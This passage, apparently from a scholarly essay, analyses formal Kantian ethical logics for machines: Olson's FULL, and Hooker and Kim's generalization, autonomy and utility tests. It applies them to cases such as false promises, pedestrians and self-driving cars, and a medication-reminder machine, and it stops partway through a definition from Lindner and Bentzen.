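Olson's paper of April 2026 presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. It is a quantified modal logic with several sorts of object, such as agents and jobs, so that a variable for an agent can't stand for a job. Its main expressions are:

- Does(a, act): agent a does the act.
- Causes(S, T): S brings about T.
- Wills(a, S): a wills that S.
- For(S, T): doing S for purpose T. This is a maxim.

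Permission, impermissibility and obligation apply to maxims, rather than to statements as they do in standard deontic logic. A maxim is impermissible if it is not permissible, and obligatory if omitting the act for the same purpose is impermissible.

Olson derives effectiveness from principles about rational agents instead of defining it separately. Rational agents never will both a statement and its denial, and they will whatever follows, given the facts, from the things they will. When they act on a maxim, they will that the act bring about its purpose. They also have to be alive to will anything.

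Let M be a maxim, UL(M) its universal law and Γ a consistent list of facts about the world. M is permissible for agent a if and only if no contradiction follows from Γ together with:

Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M)

In the first worked case, Karli makes Jan a false promise of repayment to get travel money. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes someone such a promise. Γ contains three facts: somebody else wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

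1. Karli wills the universal law. Somebody else wants travel money, so she wills a world where somebody makes a false promise.
2. Nobody in that world believes promises.
3. Promises therefore don't bring in money there, so Karli wills that her promise not cause her to have money.
4. In acting on her maxim, she wills that her promise cause her to have money.

The last two lines contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. The proof follows Korsgaard closely. Causes improves on Singh's third definition because a false promise can cause someone to have money even if there are other ways to get it.

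The premise about belief is so strong that it can rule out honest promises too. If Γ also includes the fact that one person once made a false promise, then nobody in Karli's own world believes promises. An honest promise wouldn't bring in money either, so it is impermissible by the same reasoning.

In the second case, Karli murders Jan, her rival for a job. Olson includes Korsgaard's idea of security in the purpose, which is to be hired over Jan *and* to hold the job securely. Murder achieves this only if nobody murders Karli. Γ also contains the fact that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli for the same job. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so murdering Jan doesn't get her a secure job.

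Olson admits that the existence of such a rival is a strong assumption, but defends it by saying that Karli can never be certain there isn't one. Under Hooker and Kim's diamond, uncertainty has the opposite effect. If the evidence leaves open whether Karli has a rival, she can rationally believe she has none, and this counts in her plan's favour.

In the third case, Karli's policy of never helping anyone, the contradiction is about her being alive, not about the purpose in her maxim. Olson uses this difference to define Kant's two kinds of failure. A contradiction in conception is about whether the act causes its purpose, and the resulting duty allows no latitude. If the contradiction is instead about something necessary for willing, such as being alive, it is a contradiction in the will, and the duty applies only sometimes and to some extent.

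Killing out of hatred is a problem for this classification. Under the universal law, everyone who wants somebody dead kills that person. The killing still achieves its purpose, so there is no contradiction in conception. If somebody hates Karli, she is dead in that world, which leads to a contradiction in the will. By Olson's definition, her duty not to kill out of hatred would then apply only sometimes.

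Kleingeld calls this the Latitude Problem and argues that it rests on a mistake. People who have a policy of helping may decline to help on a particular occasion, but they may never act on a policy of *not* helping. Likewise, if the maxim of killing for convenience produces either kind of contradiction, acting on it is never permissible. Olson could accept this answer by attaching the latitude to the policy of helping instead of to every duty that comes from a contradiction in the will.

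Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible unless someone can prove it permissible. This default is less cautious than it sounds, because the rule already makes a maxim permissible whenever no contradiction follows. If the fact about belief is missing from Γ, Karli's false promise becomes permissible. Adding the fact withdraws the permission, so the logic is non-monotonic. Permission again depends on not finding a contradiction, though Olson, unlike Singh, states this as a rule.

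FULL has no semantics so far, in addition to the gaps already described in its treatment of circumstances, descriptions of acts and quantifiers such as "most". Olson presents it through proofs and leaves a definition of truth in a model, including for intentional action, to future work.

### One false promise in three systems

Karli's promise shows where each system puts the facts. The entries for Singh follow the intended argument about lying.

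| | Hooker and Kim | Singh | Olson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | When a false promise will get me money, I make one. | When I am short of money, I make a false promise to get some. | I make a false promise to get money. |
| The fact about trust | Lenders would stop believing promises if everyone with this reason made false ones. | If everyone states a falsehood, nobody believes it. | People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. |
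| Where it enters | In judging what Karli can rationally believe | As a premise of the particular proof | In Γ, the list of facts about the world |
| If the fact is missing | Nobody can settle the test proposition. | The prohibition doesn't follow. | The promise is permissible. |

If half of all borrowers make false promises, Singh's premise has no consequences, because it applies only when everyone does so. Olson's premise implies that lenders believe nobody. Hooker and Kim have no fixed premise, so somebody has to find out what lenders would do. This takes more work but allows for partial trust.

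Because Singh and Olson write the facts down, a critic can dispute a premise more easily than an unstated judgment. But a proof may not use every premise written down, and the lying proof did not use the trust premise. Readers can see this because Isabelle lists the premises it used, whereas a person who judges that lenders would stop lending may not be able to list theirs.

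## Testing whether an action blocks other people's plans

Killing out of hatred is hard to rule out with the generalization test, because the killer can succeed however many other people do the same. But killing people also stops them from carrying out their plans, and the autonomy test rules it out for that reason. An action plan fails this test if reason requires the agent to believe that the plan is inconsistent with an ethical action plan of someone else who has not given informed consent. Kim and colleagues describe murder, enslavement and serious injury as extreme violations because each interferes with many plans at once. The definition is partly circular because it counts only conflicts with ethical plans.

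### Does blocking your plan contradict my own?

Hooker and Kim argue for the test from the universality of reason:

1. I block your plan for certain reasons.
2. You could conceivably have the same reasons to block a plan of mine.
3. Reasons justify the same act for everyone who has them, so I endorse your blocking my plan in that case.
4. I have therefore decided not to do something that I have decided to do, which is a contradiction.

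The third step is plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. A chess player who tries to take her opponent's queen accepts that he is just as justified in trying to take hers. She would hate to lose her queen, and accepting that he may try to take it doesn't mean she has decided to lose it.

Hooker and Kim make the stronger claim that in choosing for myself I choose for everyone. Suppose I play loud music at night whenever I feel like it, although it keeps my neighbour awake. If they are right, I have also chosen that she play loud music whenever she feels like it. I plan to sleep when I'm tired, and on some nights her music would make that impossible. But two plans can conflict on some occasions without contradicting each other. For example, I can plan to visit a parent every Sunday and to stay in bed when I'm ill. I could also remove the conflict by planning to sleep when I'm tired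 and it is quiet, although I would still dislike the noisy nights.

One of Hooker's own cases supports this reply. Suppose I tie up a burglar who is wrecking my house, which also stops the burglar from doing many innocent things. Hooker says I don't violate the burglar's autonomy as long as reason requires me to believe that the burglar would restrain me to the same degree if I were wrecking the burglar's house. He calls this *implied consent* and says that giving it must itself be a coherent action plan. So he accepts that people can coherently endorse a policy under which others block some of their ethical plans, which means that endorsing interference with one's own plans isn't always a contradiction.

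In their first paper, Hooker and Kim argue instead that an agent makes rules for all agents, that a set of rules for everyone is rational only if no rule in it interferes with another, and that anyone who adopts an interfering plan makes the set incompatible. This avoids the claim that I decide against my own decision. But universality of reason only concerns what other people may do if they have *my* reasons. My neighbour has her own reasons for planning to sleep, and it isn't obvious why my plans must fit with hers to be rational.

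So neither argument establishes a contradiction. They show that people who interfere with others must accept interference in return, which most of us would dislike. Someone who already thinks we shouldn't block each other's ethical plans can still use the test.

### What counts as a violation

Let agent a have the plan C(a) ⇒_a A(a), and let agent b have the plan C′(b) ⇒_b A′(b). Kim and colleagues call a's plan consistent with b's when:

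◇_a P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□_a P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

The part before ∨ means that a can rationally believe the two acts could both happen. The part after it means that a can rationally believe the two sets of reasons could never hold together. Either is enough, because plans whose reasons never hold together never lead to conflicting acts.

A violation is the negation of this formula, which takes two steps to derive:

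1. "Not (S or T)" is the same as "not S and not T". This gives ¬◇_a P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∧ □_a P(C(a) ∧ C′(b)).
2. If a cannot rationally believe something, reason requires a to believe that it is false. So ¬◇_a can become □_a¬, which gives □_a ¬P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∧ □_a P(C(a) ∧ C′(b)).

Agent a violates agent b's autonomy if reason requires a to believe that their two acts cannot both happen and that their two sets of reasons could hold together. If a can reasonably doubt either point, a's plan passes the test.

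The formula needs a small repair. Its first part mentions only the acts, and almost any two acts are compatible in *some* circumstances. A driver can keep going while a pedestrian walks home, as long as the pedestrian isn't in front of the car. Kim and colleagues clearly mean the circumstances that the plans describe, so the reasons should appear there too:

◇_a P(C(a) ∧ C′(b) ∧ A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□_a P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

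The formula also compares only two plans, but to pass the whole test, a's plan must be consistent with every ethical plan of everyone else. This matters when we want to stop somebody from doing wrong. Hooker says that I may grab a mugger's arm, since that blocks only the mugging, but that I may not tie and gag someone who is about to falsify a tax form. Tying them up would also block their ethical plans, such as cooking dinner. If I hid the form instead, I might be guilty of deception, but I would not violate the person's autonomy.

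### The pedestrian and the approaching car

Agent b wants to catch a bus from the other side of the street and starts to cross without noticing a car. Agent a pulls b out of the way. This is coercion, but Kim and colleagues argue that it doesn't violate b's autonomy. Let:

- Bus(b): b wishes to catch a bus.
- Stop(b): there is a bus stop across the street from b.
- Cars(b): cars are approaching b.
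- Cross(b): b crosses the street.
- About(b): b is about to cross the street.
- Prevent(a, b): a prevents b from crossing.

The two plans are:

- Bus(b) ∧ Stop(b) ∧ ¬Cars(b) ⇒_b Cross(b)
- Cars(b) ∧ About(b) ⇒_a Prevent(a, b)

Putting them into the original formula gives the test proposition:

◇_a P(Prevent(a, b) ∧ Cross(b)) ∨ ¬□_a P(Bus(b) ∧ Stop(b) ∧ ¬Cars(b) ∧ Cars(b) ∧ About(b))

The first part is false, since b can't cross while a prevents it. The second part is true because Cars(b) and ¬Cars(b) contradict each other, so the two sets of reasons can never both hold. The plans are therefore consistent. By stepping out, b has misapplied a plan to cross only when the road is clear, and a is making b follow that plan.

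If a grabs b when no car is coming, the reasons in their two plans can both hold at once, but the two acts can't both be performed, so a violates b's autonomy. The verdict also depends on b's plan. If b plans to cross whenever a bus is waiting, whatever the traffic, then pulling b back blocks that plan even if a car is coming, and violates b's autonomy if the plan is ethical. Hardly anyone crosses streets that way, so a rescuer can rationally believe that a stranger plans to cross only when the road is clear.

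### The driver with another car close behind

Driver a is going fast, with driver c close behind, when a pedestrian, b, dashes in front of a's car. If a brakes hard, c may crash into a's car. Kim and colleagues compare a's two options with b's and c's later plans. For example, b might plan to cook dinner after work, and c might plan to drive to a meeting at noon.

1. *Braking and c's plan.* The driver can rationally believe that c will stop in time and still get to the meeting. The two acts could both happen, so braking passes.
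2. *Not braking and b's plan.* Reason requires the driver to believe that the car will kill or seriously injure b, so b could not cook dinner. Nothing prevents the two sets of reasons from holding together, because someone who has just finished work can run in front of a car that has another close behind it. Not braking therefore violates b's autonomy.

In their 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues distinguish this case from a trolley dilemma, in which somebody dies whatever the agent does. Braking doesn't necessarily cause an accident, whereas they treat not braking as certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They see little point in surveying drivers about such cases, because whether the test propositions are true depends on physics. They are right about stopping distances, but whether c stops in time also depends on how quickly c reacts.

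### The earlier, one-way version

In 2018 Hooker and Kim used a special arrow for interference. A(a) ↪ ¬A′(b) means that a's doing A interferes with b's doing A′. With the subscripts that came later, a violates b's autonomy when:

□_a P(C(a) ∧ C′(b)) ∧ □_a(A(a) ↪ ¬A′(b))

The first half is the same as in the later version. The second half replaces "the acts cannot both happen" with "a's act interferes with b's". Unlike incompatibility, interference has a direction. Your pulling me off the street interferes with my crossing it, but Hooker and Kim don't want to say that my crossing interferes with your pulling.

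The later version loses this direction. Suppose Anna plans to read on a park bench, and Ben plans to drag her off so that he can lie down. She can't keep reading there while he drags her away, and both sets of reasons can hold at once. By the later formula, each plan is therefore inconsistent with the other. Anna's plan passes only if Ben's is unethical for some other reason, since unethical plans don't count. With the one-way arrow, only Ben interferes with the other's plan.

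The arrow's disadvantage is that Hooker and Kim don't define it. They assume that interference is clear enough for practical purposes, and say that violations generally involve coercion, injury that impairs someone, suppression of a person's rational faculties, or death. Ben's act is an easy case, but it is harder to say who is interfering when one person stands in a narrow doorway and another wants to get through. The later formula doesn't require this judgment because it uses only operators from the other tests.

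### A bomb in a crowd

The 2018 version also covers groups. Let b₁ to bₙ be the members of a group, each with a plan. Then a violates their *joint autonomy* when:

□_a P(C(a) ∧ C₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(bₙ)) ∧ □_a(A(a) ↪ ¬(A₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(bₙ)))

Hooker uses the example of someone who throws a bomb into a crowd to explain why an action must be tested against everyone's plans together. Suppose the crowd has 100 people, and each plans to walk home. The thrower doesn't know whom the bomb will hurt, and can rationally believe of any one person that they will escape. Throwing the bomb therefore passes the test against each person's plan separately. But the thrower can't rationally believe that all 100 people will walk home, so throwing the bomb violates their joint autonomy. Similarly, Anna could rationally believe that her covered coin shows heads, or that it shows tails, but not both.

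Hooker's statement in words requires the group's plans to be consistent with one another, but the formula omits this condition. Suppose two strangers each plan to take the only taxi at the station. They can't both take it, whatever I do. Without the extra condition, a group version of the later formula would imply that every action of mine, such as tying my shoes, violates their joint autonomy.

Kim and colleagues mention joint autonomy in a footnote and refer readers to the 2018 paper for the formula. Their own formula omits groups, but not because the relation is symmetric. It could cover groups if it listed more plans.

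### The patient who refuses medication

Hooker and Kim developed the autonomy test partly in response to a case from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. A doctor has prescribed a medicine that will make a patient slightly more comfortable if taken at a certain time. A machine reminds the patient to take it, but the patient refuses. The question is whether the machine should notify a supervisor.

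Anderson and Anderson score each option on three duties. Hooker and Kim illustrate the scores like this:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Anderson and Anderson accept two biomedical ethicists' judgment that the right answer is not to notify. Their software found a principle that fits the experts' answers to this case and its variations: a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision isn't fully autonomous and there is either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

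Hooker and Kim object to putting a number on autonomy. They imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 stockholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. With a single stockholder, −2 would be enough. The value of her autonomy would then depend on how many people profit from violating it, which is absurd.

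This is a good objection to any system that adds up the scores. It applies less clearly to the principle the software found, which has conditions and thresholds but no sum. Anderson and Anderson could add a rule that no amount of benefit to others justifies certain violations. They would still need experts to identify those violations, and Hooker and Kim don't want to depend on experts' intuitions.

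Hooker and Kim also deny that notifying the supervisor violates the patient's autonomy. They argue that the patient's wish to keep the refusal secret is a desire, not an action plan. Notification doesn't force the patient to take the medicine, and the patient can still carry out a plan of not personally telling the supervisor. But whether notification blocks the patient's plan depends on how we describe it. The machine blocks a plan of "keeping the refusal from the staff" but not one of "saying nothing to the staff". People do plan to keep secrets, so calling this a mere desire seems hasty.

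### Consent as a condition in the plan

To get a real conflict, Hooker and Kim change the case so that a patient who refuses the medicine loses some privileges. In their 2019 essay the medicine keeps the patient from becoming disoriented, and the nursing home confines disoriented patients to the building because of the busy streets outside. They say that the machine may still notify the staff if the patient agreed to this policy on entering the home. Let:

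- Consent(b): b has given informed consent to notification.
- Takes(b): b takes the medicine at the prescribed time.
- Wants(b): b wants to use the privileges that b would lose by refusing.
- Uses(b): b uses them.
- Notify(a, b): the machine a informs a supervisor that b has not taken the medicine.

The machine's rule is Consent(b) ∧ ¬Takes(b) ⇒_a Notify(a, b). Hooker and Kim give the patient two plans:

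- Takes(b) ∧ Wants(b) ⇒_b Uses(b)
- ¬Consent(b) ∧ ¬Takes(b) ∧ Wants(b) ⇒_b Uses(b)

The second plan must include ¬Consent(b) because a patient who has agreed to lose the privileges can't rationally plan to use them after refusing the medicine. Notification always interferes with using the privileges, so the result depends on whether the machine's reasons and the patient's reasons could both hold at the same time.

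| The machine notifies if | The patient uses the privileges if | Could both hold? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b consented and didn't take the medicine | b took it and wants to use them | No: took it and didn't take it | No |
| b consented and didn't take the medicine | b didn't consent, didn't take it and wants to use them | No: consented and didn't consent | No |
| b didn't take the medicine | b didn't consent, didn't take it and wants to use them | Yes | Yes |

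The machine in the last row notifies the supervisor without asking for consent first. Its rule violates the autonomy of any patient who has the second plan.

Consent works here as a clear road did in the bus-stop case. In Hooker and Kim's surgery example, a patient who plans to travel next month signs a release that mentions possible complications. The plan becomes "if there are no complications, travel next month", and complications don't interfere with it.

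The method has more trouble with patients who change their minds. If Consent(b) means that b agreed on entering the home, a patient who no longer agrees is still bound by that agreement. This doesn't fit medical ethics very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a consent requirement that lets a single patient veto some interventions, even against the will of many expert physicians. If Consent(b) instead means that b agrees now, a patient can withdraw consent while refusing the medicine, and the machine may then never notify anyone. Hooker and Kim require that the patient understand the consequences and have realistic alternatives to consenting, but they don't say how long consent lasts.

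McDonald objects that people can consent to things that are wrong. Someone might plan to be sold into slavery, or a driver might sign a contract under which a self-driving car keeps its doors locked unless the driver is going to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. Because the driver has agreed, keeping the doors locked passes the autonomy test, but a driver who can't get out of the car hardly seems autonomous. McDonald would rule out such agreements with Kant's ban on using people merely as means.

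Hooker and Kim's requirement that consenting be a coherent plan might exclude slavery, but they would have to explain what is incoherent about consenting to it, since all of the slave's later plans could include "if my owner allows it". They can fairly reply that the tests are only necessary conditions, so an agreement may pass this one and still be wrong. This also means that the formula protects the plans people have, even if those people have given up nearly all control over their lives.

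### The last slice of brie

McDonald's simplest counterexample is a party with one slice of brie left. Two guests want it, and the first to reach the table takes it, which is not wrong. But suppose each guest plans to take the slice because they want it and it is on the plate. Both plans fail the test, since both guests can have these reasons at once but only one can take the slice. Applied strictly, the test would require both guests to leave it alone.

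The obvious repair is to add "if it is still there" to each plan. This doesn't quite work, because the slice is still there for both guests until one of them takes it. If they reach for it at the same moment, both sets of reasons hold and the acts still conflict. A condition that only one guest can meet works better. Let First(x) mean that x reaches the plate before anyone else:

- Wants(a) ∧ First(a) ⇒_a Takes(a)
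- Wants(b) ∧ First(b) ⇒_b Takes(b)

First(a) and First(b) can't both be true, so the plans are consistent.

This repair is fair for most guests because it describes what they actually planned. Hardly any of them intend to take cheese out of another guest's hand. Hooker and Kim require an action plan to describe the agent's reasoning correctly, so the plan should have included the condition about being first from the start.

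But if we may add such conditions whenever plans conflict, the test no longer protects anyone. Suppose a mugger stops Anna on her way home. If we write her plan as "walk home if nobody stops me", the mugger doesn't interfere with it. Anna does know that she can't walk home if somebody ties her up, but she hasn't agreed to let muggers stop her, whereas guests at a party do accept that whoever gets to the plate first may have the cheese.

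So we need to know both that b's plan would in fact give way and that b accepts giving way to this kind of act, as people do in races, job applications and the search for a parking space. A survey could find out what people accept, but the formula can include the answer only through conditions already written into the plans. The brie case is easier under the one-way version, because taking the slice involves no coercion or injury and we can deny that it is interference. But that answer depends on the arrow, which is undefined.

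### Safe outcomes that are possible but unlikely

Braking passed the test because the driver behind could *possibly* stop in time, which is enough for Kim and colleagues. The formula doesn't include probabilities, so any chance of a safe outcome, however small, makes ◇_a P(…) true. The chances in this table are invented.

| Plan | Invented chance of blocking someone's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
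| Brake with the other car well back | 1% | passes |
| Fire a revolver at a sleeping stranger, with one bullet in six chambers | 17% | passes |
| Brake with the other car almost touching | 99% | passes |
| Drive on when the pedestrian might just leap clear | 99.9% | passes |
| Drive on when the pedestrian can't possibly get away | 100% | fails |

The test rules out an action only when the harm is certain, so a 99.9% risk passes just as a 1% risk does. Shooting at a stranger for fun passes as long as one chamber of the revolver is empty. This also undermines Kim and colleagues' verdict on the driver, which assumes that the car is certain to kill or badly injure the pedestrian. Pedestrians sometimes leap clear. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of that counts as possible, driving on passes, and the autonomy test doesn't require the driver to brake.

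We could replace possibility with a limit on risk, so that a plan passes only if the agent can rationally believe that the chance of blocking someone's plan is below, say, 1%. This rules out the revolver. But when the car behind is almost touching, both braking and driving on exceed the limit, so no plan passes. Unlike the utility test, this test doesn't compare the risks, so it can't identify the less dangerous option.

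Hooker treats risk differently when he discusses the Ford Pinto, a car from the 1970s with a defective fuel tank. Ford decided not to fix 12.5 million of the cars, although it projected that the repair would prevent 180 deaths. That is about one death for every 70,000 cars, so Ford could rationally believe of any particular driver that nothing would happen. Hooker nevertheless concludes that Ford violated autonomy, because its managers were rationally constrained to believe that deaths and serious injuries would result. This is joint autonomy again, with the drivers in place of the crowd. It is physically possible for all the drivers to survive, but if the deaths were independent and 180 was the correct average, the chance of that would be roughly one in 10⁷⁸. Hooker reasonably treats that as no chance, so he can't also count every improbable outcome as possible.

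Once near-certainty is enough, ordinary cars are a problem too, because anyone who sells millions of them can be sure that some will kill people. Hooker answers that customers knowingly accept the usual risks of riding in a car, but not those of a defect they don't know about. This doesn't cover pedestrians, who haven't bought anything. *Implied consent* might cover pedestrians who also drive, since they impose the same risk on others, but it is hard to see how it covers a child walking to school. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* reports that philosophers widely assume driving is a clear example of permissible risk, and that most would reject an otherwise plausible theory if it forbade driving.

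## Comparing utilities and reaching a verdict

A driver sometimes has only dangerous options, and the autonomy test can't rank them. The utility test can, because it compares how much good the agent can expect from each act. With C, A and A′ short for C(a), A(a) and A′(a), its formula is:

◇_a ∀A′( E(C, A′) → u(C, A) ≥ u(C, A′) )

Here u(C, A) is the total expected utility if a does A in circumstances C, which is the benefits to everyone minus the harms, each weighted by its probability. E(C, A′) means that a could do A′ in the same circumstances and that the plan C(a) ⇒_a A′(a) passes the generalization and autonomy tests. The formula therefore means that a can rationally believe that no available act passing those two tests would do more good than A. It is second-order because the quantifier ∀A′ ranges over acts instead of agents.

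Kim and colleagues put the comparison inside ◇_a so that an act isn't wrong merely because a reasonable belief turns out to be false. If a doctor prescribes the drug best supported by all the evidence and the patient has an allergy nobody could have known about, the prescription still passes. Although u already averages over possible outcomes, the evidence may not settle those averages. The diamond allows for this too, so if the doctor can't tell which of two drugs does more good on average, prescribing either one passes.

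E excludes some terrible acts from the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes a surgeon who could save five patients by taking organs from an unwilling donor. Doing so would save more lives than it would end, but it would block the donor's plans, so it fails the autonomy test and E is false of it. Leaving the donor alone can then pass the utility test even though five people die. Hooker and Kim's original formula had no E and stated the restriction in words. McDonald quotes that formula and describes the test as a comparison with any other act one could perform, which makes the test sound stricter than it is.

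### Merging into traffic

Kim and colleagues illustrate the test with a driver who wants to enter a main road and could move into the traffic without waiting for a gap. In some places other drivers consider this wrong and don't expect it, while elsewhere they expect it and make room.

Suppose pulling in immediately saves the merging driver time worth 10 units, while a driver on the main road loses 2 units by having to slow down. In a crash, the two drivers lose 10,000 units in total, split equally between them. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

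| Local custom | Act | Chance of a crash | Expected crash cost | Time gained minus time lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers expect others to wait | Pull in | 0.5% | −50 | 8 | −42 |
| Drivers expect others to wait | Wait | 0.01% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Drivers expect others to pull in | Pull in | 0.02% | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Drivers expect others to pull in | Wait | 0.01% | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Pulling in fails where drivers expect others to wait, because its utility of −42 is less than −1. It passes where they expect others to pull in. With these numbers, the verdict changes when the chance of a crash from pulling in reaches 0.09%. Local opinion matters here only because it affects how drivers behave, and so how likely a crash is.

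The generalization test doesn't distinguish the two places. If everyone pulled in without waiting, drivers on the main road would learn to expect it, and the plan would work anywhere. The utility test instead uses other people's current habits.

People and machines may also need different rules on the same road. In their journal version, Kim and colleagues mention evidence that people may expect machines to follow different norms. If drivers make room for a human who pulls in but expect a self-driving car to wait, the car's designer should use the first two rows of the table even where human drivers can use the last two.

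### Why add everything up?

Kim and colleagues base the test on the claim that something like happiness is valuable whoever has it. This is a reason to count everyone's happiness, but it doesn't show that we should maximize the total, as they acknowledge in a footnote. One might instead maximize the utility of the worst-off person, as in John Rawls's difference principle, or combine total utility with equity. They use the plain sum because they consider it close enough for many practical applications.

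It may not be close enough for merging traffic. Where drivers expect others to pull in, doing so gives the merging driver 9 units of utility and the driver on the main road −3. Waiting gives each of them −0.5. The total is higher if the merging driver pulls in, but the worst-off person does better if the merging driver waits. The verdict of a mixed rule depends on how much weight it gives the worst-off person. If we add twice that person's utility to the total, pulling in scores 0 and waiting scores −2. If we add three times that utility, waiting scores higher, at −2.5 against −3.

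### Demanding too much

In the last two rows of the table, the utility test allows the driver to pull in but not to wait, because waiting produces −1 when the driver could have produced 6. Under this test, a nervous learner who waits for a gap there is acting unethically, which is hard to accept.

McDonald objects that the test leaves no room for acts that are good but go beyond duty. Anyone who isn't living like a saint could probably be doing more good. McDonald also doubts that people would want machines built on this principle. For example, a passenger who asks a self-driving car to go to a shop for some brie doesn't want to hear about more beneficial things to do.

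Kim and colleagues' partial answer about the car is that driving the passenger to a food bank instead would block the passenger's plan, so E can exclude it. But the passenger is an agent too, and nothing excludes the passenger's own option of going to the food bank. The trip to the shop is therefore unethical unless the passenger can rationally believe that buying cheese does at least as much good.

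We could weaken the test so that a plan fails only if some alternative would do *much* more good. This would excuse the learner and perhaps the passenger. However, someone would have to choose the threshold, because it doesn't follow from the universality of reason.

### Putting the three tests together

Suppose an ambulance driver is taking medicine to a clinic and there is no emergency. The driver has four options, with invented utilities:

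| Act | Generalization | Autonomy | Utility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the siren to save time | fails | passes | 12 | rejected |
| Tow a legally parked car out of the way | passes | fails | 10 | rejected |
| Take the main road | passes | passes | 8 | passes all three |
| Take the scenic road | passes | passes | 5 | rejected, since the main road does more good |

The order of the tests matters because, if the driver compared utilities first, using the siren would rank highest and taking the main road would count as doing too little good.

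This procedure assumes that we can finish the autonomy test before starting the utility test. But the autonomy test protects only ethical plans, and a plan must pass the utility test to be ethical. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it violates the generalization or utility principle, or if it interferes with a plan that violates neither, "and so on recursively".

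A recursive definition works if each step leads to a simpler case and the steps eventually end. These steps may never end. Suppose Anna and Ben share a flat with thin walls. At eight o'clock Anna plans to practise the trumpet and Ben plans to record an audiobook, which he can't do while she plays. Both plans pass the generalization test, and the total utility is the same whichever of them goes ahead. Each plan is then ethical exactly when the other is not:

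| Anna's plan | Ben's plan | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| ethical | ethical | No. Each blocks an ethical plan, so neither is ethical. |
| ethical | unethical | Yes |
| unethical | ethical | Yes |
| unethical | unethical | No. Neither blocks an ethical plan, so both are ethical. |

The definition allows two answers and gives no reason to prefer one. Applying it repeatedly doesn't help. If we start by counting both plans as ethical, the next round makes both unethical, because each blocks an ethical plan. The round after that makes both ethical again, and the results alternate forever.

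Three people can produce a case with no answer if interference has a direction, as it did in Hooker and Kim's 2018 version. Suppose Anna's plan interferes only with Ben's, Ben's only with Carl's, and Carl's only with Anna's. If Anna's plan is ethical, Ben's is unethical, so Carl's is ethical, which makes Anna's unethical. If we instead assume that Anna's plan is unethical, the same steps make it ethical.

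Comparing utilities can sometimes resolve the deadlock. If Anna's practice does more good than Ben's recording, his plan fails the utility test, because he could do more good by giving way. His plan is then no longer protected, and Anna may play. The deadlock remains only if each can rationally believe that their own plan does at least as much good as giving way.

But breaking the circle like this leaves people who have done nothing wrong unprotected. If autonomy protects only plans that pass the utility test, it doesn't protect someone who is reading on a park bench and could be volunteering instead. Anyone could drag that person away without violating their autonomy, unless this also blocked another of their plans that did as much good as any alternative. It would be better to protect every plan that passes the other two tests, whether or not it maximizes utility. That removes utility from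 the circle, but it also deadlocks Anna and Ben again, even when one of their plans would do more good.

A stopping rule would have to specify whether plans whose status never settles count as ethical. If they do, both plans fail and nobody may use the flat at eight. If they count as unethical, both pass, and the autonomy test doesn't stop Anna from ruining the recording. To let exactly one plan through, the rule would need a tiebreaker, such as who asked first or a coin toss, but no tiebreaker follows from the three formulas.

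### Two cases that pass every test

McDonald describes two policies for self-driving cars that seem wrong although they pass all three tests.

*Lock* is the contract that keeps a car's doors locked unless the driver is going to do the most good for the most people. It passes the autonomy test because the driver has agreed to it, and the generalization test because everyone could sign such a contract. McDonald also considers it certain to maximize utility.

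In *Veer*, everyone has a self-driving car with a policy for unavoidable crashes. To save the people inside, the car may swerve towards a pedestrian, or a group of pedestrians smaller than the number of people in the car. Everyone can have this policy, everyone has consented to it, and more people survive. McDonald based the case on John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment about killing some people to save others.

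Both cases need generous assumptions. Hooker and Kim's conditions for consent include realistic alternatives, so *Lock* fails if nobody sells cars without the clause. Its utility is also uncertain, since a driver who refuses to cooperate sits in the car and does no good. On real streets, *Veer* would fail the autonomy test because some pedestrians are small children, who can't consent to anything. But McDonald can stipulate that everyone has consented freely, and the policy is still unacceptable.

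Kim and colleagues never claimed that passing every test makes a plan ethical, so they could agree that both policies are wrong. This defence is weakened by the role of E in the utility test. If an unethical act satisfies E because a test is missing, it can make an innocent act fail. Suppose a car carrying four people can swerve and kill one pedestrian, or go straight and kill all four. If swerving passes the generalization and autonomy tests, it satisfies E, and going straight fails the utility test because it kills three more people. The tests therefore *require* the car to swerve. The utility test is reliable only if the other tests already exclude every wrong act that would do more good.

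### Treating people merely as means

McDonald's remedy is Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating anyone, including oneself, merely as a means. On this view, the contract in *Lock* uses the driver's future self merely to maximize utility, and *Veer* uses bystanders merely to save the people in the car. The formula also requires us to treat people as ends, which gives us positive duties to further their aims. To correct the utility test, Hooker and Kim would have to include the ban on treating people merely as means in E.

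The ban probably doesn't cover *Veer*. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we use someone only if we do something to them intentionally and intend their presence or participation to help achieve our end. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child isn't using the spectator. Similarly, hitting the pedestrian doesn't help save the passengers, since swerving onto an empty pavement would save them just as well. Hitting the pedestrian may be very wrong, but for some reason other than use. According to the encyclopedia, Kant also held that avoiding the mere use of people doesn't guarantee that we act rightly, so the ban would be one more necessary condition.

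Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen made the ban precise enough for a computer in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. Their model of a situation lists the available acts, the consequences and their causes, the goals of each act, and whom each act or consequence affects, for better or worse. One thing causes another if both happen and the other would not have happened without it. They define:

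- *End*: an act treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them.
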